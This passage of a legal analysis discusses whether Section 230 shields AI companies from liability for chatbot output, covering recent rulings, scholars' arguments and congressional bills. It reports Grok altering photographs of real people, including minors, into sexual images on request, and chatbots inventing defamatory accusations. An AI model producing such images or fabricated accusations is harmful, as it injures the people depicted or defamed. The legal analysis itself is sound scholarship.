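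On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar suit over scam advertisements. Those plaintiffs blamed the algorithms that had spread the advertisements, but he held that the algorithms were neutral tools because the scammers alone had chosen the fraudulent content. He therefore protected Meta for distributing scam advertisements but not for helping to write them. Using AI only to remove material also seems to be protected. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts* cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the same federal court held that a website kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate content.

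But on June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* suit under a federal statute that blocks many state-law class actions over false statements in securities sales. The plaintiffs' best argument against Section 230 had been that Meta itself made the false statements, and that same argument brought the case within the securities statute. Eric Goldman's blog reports that a judge in the same court applied this reasoning to two related suits in July. The dismissal ended *Bouck* before the court determined who wrote the advertisements.

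### Grok's images

Several suits against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raise the question of who created a picture made with AI. Users of X gave xAI's chatbot, Grok, photographs of real people and asked it to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has a child with Musk, sued in a New York state court on January 15, 2026 (Baldocchi, *Defective by Design?*). A class action followed in California eight days later. Its central allegation is that xAI knew of the danger and failed to build in safeguards (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026). In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued over sexual images they say Grok made from photographs of them. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, thought their case could test the boundaries of Section 230.

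These suits have produced no Section 230 ruling so far, and the known disputes have been about procedure. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that a New York judge refused in July to delay the transfer of one suit to Texas. xAI also wants to move a California case there. Kim's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on July 30 a California judge let a group of women continue under pseudonyms.

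xAI would have a better neutral-tool argument than OpenAI had in Walters's case, because Riehl asked an innocent question, whereas Grok's users asked for the abuse. But what harms the victim is the image, and the user had only an ordinary photograph until Grok altered it. If judges follow *Bouck*, the user's request will not be enough to make the image somebody else's content. X might still have protection for hosting copies that users posted themselves.

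### When a company can appeal

An August 2026 ruling affects how soon appeals courts will take up these questions. Thousands of plaintiffs, including many states, accuse Meta of making Facebook and Instagram addictive to young people. A federal trial judge in California held that Section 230 barred some of their claims but let others continue. Meta appealed immediately, although a defendant normally has to wait until the case is over to appeal a decision that lets claims continue.

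An appeal before final judgment had to fit a narrow exception for rulings that an appeals court could not effectively review later. Whether a ruling qualifies depends on whether Section 230 is an immunity from suit or only a defense to liability. An immunity from suit gives a company the right not to go through a trial, so an appeal afterwards comes too late. If Section 230 is only a defense to liability, an appeals court can still overturn a wrong judgment after trial.

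On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that Section 230 is a defense to liability rather than a right to avoid trial, and dismissed the appeal. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen reasoned that a right to avoid trial normally has to be explicit, as in an antitrust provision where Congress expressly spared defendants the "cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial". She acknowledged that her court had sometimes called Section 230 an "immunity from suit", but it had never had to decide whether that was accurate. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion as Nguyen in 2016.

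Meta's best textual argument was the sentence that "no cause of action may be brought" under conflicting state law. Nguyen replied that the House-Senate committee had added this sentence among what its report called "minor modifications", where a new immunity from suit would be surprising. Kosseff's history of the statute makes that reply less convincing. By his account, the committee's small edits fundamentally changed the bill and turned it toward keeping lawsuits out of court. But he wrote this in 2023, before the ruling, and it does not answer Nguyen's main point that Congress never expressly promised freedom from trial.

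Critics of the ruling think it takes away much of the law's practical value. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns of long and costly lawsuits for services of every size. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) is harsher. The cost is real, especially for a small website, but Techdirt's title overstates the change, because a trial judge can still dismiss a suit under Section 230 at the start, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. A company that loses that motion now needs permission to appeal early, and without it must exchange evidence and perhaps go to trial.

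The Ninth Circuit did not mention AI, but many large AI companies are headquartered in California and will often be sued there. Even if *Bouck* had survived the securities statute, Meta would have had no right to appeal the March ruling immediately. An AI company in that position may prefer to settle, as Character Technologies did. If it does, no appeals court will decide whether the company or someone else provided the output.

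## Where other scholars agree and disagree

No appeals court has decided whether Section 230 covers AI output, so most of the debate has taken place in articles, blog posts and Senate hearings. Much of it dates from the first half of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. Some scholars who took opposite sides at the time agree about the invented accusation against the dentist and disagree mainly about milder cases.

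### The case against protection

Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, gave the simplest version of the argument against immunity in a 2023 remark to The Washington Post, which Reason quotes. He said a service that wants immunity "must not have contributed to the creation or development" of the content, so Section 230 will not protect against lawsuits over what ChatGPT creates. Ron Wyden agrees. Cox also told Marketplace that the law has largely worked, and that Congress will have to make new trade-offs as new issues come up.

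Cox and Wyden's opinion doesn't settle the matter, because they gave it 27 years after the vote, and the House-Senate committee, not they, added "another", the word that most clearly excludes a service's own content. Cox's rule is also stricter than the material contribution test, since even correcting a user's grammar contributes to the text.

In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, Matt Perault (2023), who now heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reached the same conclusion as Cox but regretted it. He found it hard to imagine a court deciding that a model that drafts text on request does not develop it at least "in part". Twitter, by contrast, does not draft its users' tweets. He acknowledged that Section 230 might protect the same model in a product that only ranks search results or highlights passages in them.

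His regret was that a company open to suits under the laws of every state might restrict what its model can write, offer it only to vetted users, or withdraw it from some states. Google and Microsoft can pay for the lawyers, but a startup often can't. Kosseff makes a similar argument about Facebook's early years, although Facebook was hosting what other people wrote.

Perault's forecast looks too pessimistic so far. Companies have built chatbots into search engines and office software even though, in nearly four years, no court is known to have ruled that Section 230 protects a chatbot's own answers. His worry about small firms is harder to check, because nobody can count the startups that never launched.

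Eugene Volokh, a law professor, agrees with Perault about the text. In *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that a language model takes its words from other people's writing, but so does everyone else. Courts have held that a blogger who copies somebody's defamatory post onto his own site is immune. But a blogger who takes single words from many pages and arranges them into a new libel is responsible for it, and Volokh thinks an AI company is in the same position.

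He also argues that if the company behind a chatbot were immune, a person the chatbot libeled would have no one to sue. If Alan defames Betty on his WordPress blog, she can at least in theory sue Alan, and readers know that the words are his and not WordPress's. A libel composed by a chatbot has no human author, and readers may believe it because they trust the program.

One could answer that Section 230 left Kenneth Zeran in much the same position. Still, Volokh's distinction seems right, because somebody did write the posts about Zeran, and the statute left that person liable. Volokh's argument is much weaker for the polished review, where the dentist can sue the user who made up the story. The right to sue also doesn't guarantee much, since Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI on ordinary defamation grounds.

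In First Amendment Watch's *Eugene Volokh on Section 230, Generative AI and the First Amendment*, Volokh argues that the First Amendment protects AI output, partly because people have a right to read it and to use it in their own writing. A chatbot's false claims about the government would therefore be protected, as a newspaper's are, while libel of a private person would not. He also acknowledges, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, that perhaps the strongest argument for immunity is that a chatbot's answer can be a valuable first step in a user's research. That is a reason for Congress to protect AI companies, but it does little to show that Section 230 already protects them.

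### Miers's case for protection, and her change of mind

Jess Miers, then legal advocacy counsel at the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, replied to Perault in a March 2023 Techdirt article. She pointed out that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user types something, and compared it to the open text box on Roommates.com. Reason's *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* endorses her argument.

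Miers also relied on the search engine cases. Besides *O'Kroley*, she cited *Obado v. Magedson*, which protected search engines when results and suggested searches linked a man's name with the word "criminal". She thought ChatGPT did something similar, since its output was "entirely composed of third-party information scraped from the web".

A commenter asked what would happen if a model combined patterns from different places and reached a conclusion nobody had published. Miers answered that she thought her strongest argument was that the user who writes the prompt creates the content. She considered the remixing argument weaker. She added "who knows" about an AI that acts without human prompting.

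The problem with the argument from prompts is that a ghostwriter also writes only when asked. Someone who requests a short biography of a dentist has not written any lie it contains. The argument is much stronger when the prompt already contains the accusation.

Miers also argued that because a chatbot has to respond to whatever users type, a malicious user could bait it into an unlawful answer and then sue. Defamation law already guards against some of these suits, because a plaintiff must show that the statement reached someone else, but the company would still have to pay a lawyer to raise that defense. She also feared that companies without immunity might stop building safeguards, whereas Perault expected liability to push engineers to make harmful answers rarer. Either could happen, depending on whether courts treat safeguards as evidence of care or as evidence that the company shaped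 the answer.

By January 2026 Miers was a law professor at the University of Akron and had changed her mind about whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. She told Reason that chatbots "don't merely 'remix' third-party content" but express their developers' editorial framing. In her view, that makes the companies "at least partial 'creators'" of the output, so Section 230 does not protect them.

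She finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when it has taken reasonable precautions and a user deliberately gets around them, and she expects generative AI to eventually need its own immunity. The same article calls a blanket ban on Section 230 protection "a big mistake", but those are the magazine's words, not hers. A month later, at the Cato Institute, she still argued that the existing law protects edits that don't change a user's meaning. The two positions are consistent if she now distinguishes editing from composing.

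### How much a model may borrow

Bambauer and Surdeanu (2023), in *Authorbots*, claim a larger role for Section 230 than most commentators do, including Cox and Wyden. Derek Bambauer was a law professor and Mihai Surdeanu a computer scientist at the University of Arizona. However, they think Section 230 does not apply when a chatbot makes an accusation that nothing in its training data supports, because the chatbot is probably at least partly responsible for it.

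They expect protection when a chatbot restates a claim from its training data without changing the meaning, especially when it repeats the claim almost word for word. Volokh cites their essay for this distinction and concedes in a footnote that an accurate summary may still be immune. The two sides are therefore fairly close.

It can be hard to prove whether a chatbot copied an answer from its training data or generated a new one. ChatGPT did not record where its phrases came from, so Bambauer and Surdeanu expect courts to treat a close match in the training data as copying, however the model produced the text. They see a benefit in this, because a company accused of libel would have a reason to search its data for the original, which it could then use in its defense and remove. The person suing usually can't make that search, so a court would need some way to test what the company reports.

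They are less certain about leading questions. A court might call ChatGPT a neutral tool if it defamed people mainly when users pushed it to, but not if it often did so in response to innocent requests. In the Walters case, the journalist had only asked for a summary of a lawsuit, but one case does not show how often innocent requests lead to defamation.

Their policy argument has held up less well. They wanted the law to protect ChatGPT early in its development, partly because few people took its answers seriously. That reason for excusing false answers weakens as more people rely on chatbots for facts.

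Henderson and colleagues think the answer depends more on how the system is built. A system that can only quote is likely, but not certain, to be protected. They describe one that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered by quoting a medical website's list of what not to do. The system made this dangerous mistake even though every word came from the website. A system that looks up pages and then writes its own summary runs a greater risk, because it can add claims that none of the pages contain. A citation may even make this worse by making the added claim seem more authoritative.

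How a company trains its model also affects its claim to immunity under Section 230. A company that hires contractors to write sample answers and refine the model's messages looks more like an author, while ratings from ordinary users may count as somebody else's contribution. This creates an awkward incentive, because a company might keep its immunity if it passes along horrific quotations but lose it if it trains its model to avoid them. Copying more from a single source also strengthens a company's position under Section 230 but weakens its claim to fair use under copyright law.

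Kosseff finds that every version of the 1996 law was meant partly to give services the freedom to moderate. Henderson and colleagues say the law may now discourage the moderation it was meant to encourage. They would read subsection (c)(2), which protects good-faith removal, to mean that a company should not face greater liability because it tried to remove false speech. That reading seems fair but limited. Training a model to avoid libel is often part of training it to write, and a rule about removing material does not obviously protect the text that remains.

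A test this detailed would also be slow. A judge can usually tell from a complaint that a user wrote a Facebook post, but not how a company trained its model. The parties might have to exchange technical evidence before the judge could rule, an expense Section 230 usually spares them. Henderson and colleagues accept this difficulty because they think both simple rules are worse. Protecting all AI output would ignore how much of it is new, while protecting none might make it impossible to offer some models and might weaken the protection of other services.

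### What they would say about the dentist

Of these arguments, only Miers's from 2023 would protect the company for the invented story about Anna Reyes's lost license, and she has since abandoned an important part of it. Nearly everyone would protect the company for the exact quotation from the newspaper. Perault's exception for highlighted search results comes close to covering the quotation, and Volokh distinguishes such excerpts from text that a program composes.

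The scholars disagree about the polished complaint over the two fillings. Under Cox's wording, the company loses because its chatbot helped create the sentence. Perault's argument suggests the same result, since the model drafted text at a user's request. Miers would protect the company, then and now. Bambauer and Surdeanu probably would too, because the chatbot added no new claim. Volokh objects to programs that produce accusations from text that contained none, but here the user's draft already contained the accusation. Henderson and colleagues argue that the more a model reuses the user's own material, the more it resembles a platform.

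Kosseff's reading of the word "another" in Section 230 is consistent with most scholars' view of stories the AI invents, but it does not settle how much rewriting turns a user's complaint into the company's own content.

### Whether Congress should settle it

In 2023, Perault considered several amendments to Section 230. Congress could delete "in part" from the definition of an information content provider, so that a company would lose protection only if it were wholly responsible for the content. That would protect most output generated from users' prompts, but it might also have protected Roommates.com for its discriminatory menus, since users chose the answers. Congress could instead declare that a language model answering a query is not a content provider. Perault thought this too generous, because companies would have little reason to prevent unlawful answers.

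He preferred a separate law that gave AI companies a narrow immunity for two years while researchers collected data on what the models produced. Henderson and colleagues suggested a more permanent safe harbor for companies that follow good practices for reducing false speech. Miers also called for a tailored immunity. These proposals suggest that people who disagree about the present law might accept a similar compromise.

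Perault doubted that Congress would pass anything of the kind, and the first prominent bill went in the opposite direction. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* that the bill would remove AI companies' immunity in cases "involving the use or provision of generative AI". By that description, the company would lose protection for the newspaper quotation as well as the invented story. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* sided with Miers's original argument against the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

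The Senate Commerce Committee returned to the question on March 18, 2026. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that AI output belongs to the company that designed and trained the model. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) wrote that the statute was already clear on this, but he wanted Congress to confirm it because *Zeran* had shown how far one early ruling could spread. He would keep the protection for hosts, so Facebook would still be immune when a user posted an AI image made elsewhere.

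Nobody on the panel argued that Section 230 should cover AI output. According to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute called the law vital to free speech online but said it does not cover output that comes from the AI companies themselves. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who also defended the law, mentioned the view that AI output is unprotected and did not dispute it. She added that ordinary tort law is more flexible and can adapt as AI changes.

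That is a reasonable argument for waiting. A statute could spare victims years of litigation over whether they may sue, but one that covered all "generative AI" would treat a chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime the same as one that corrects spelling. A narrower amendment could deny protection for harmful claims that the model adds and leave the rest to the courts. It would mostly confirm the material contribution test, though judges would still have to decide what the model had added.

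Other proposals avoid the question of authorship. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Hawley's GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, so a prosecutor would not need to show that the company wrote the messages, but the bill would not help the dentist.

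Repealing Section 230 would end the argument over whether it covers chatbots, but it would also expose every website that hosts users' posts to lawsuits. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill would repeal it after two years, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, had once called for repeal himself, but at the March hearing he warned that it would lead platforms to censor more. Lima-Strong saw little sign that senators agreed on any smaller change.

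Negotiations have since moved toward broader AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If an override covered defamation claims, an AI company could escape a libel suit even without Section 230's protection.

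Kosseff is not known to have taken a position on any of these AI proposals. Citron's duty-of-care plan did not persuade him that Section 230 needed to change, but he tolerates some product-design suits, so he does not oppose every limit on the law. A supporter of Section 230 could similarly want it not to cover AI output, so that websites hosting users' posts aren't blamed for what chatbots write, but Kosseff has not made that argument. His history of Section 230 gives a reason to be careful with amendments that look minor, such as deleting "in part", because similarly small edits changed the original bill's meaning.
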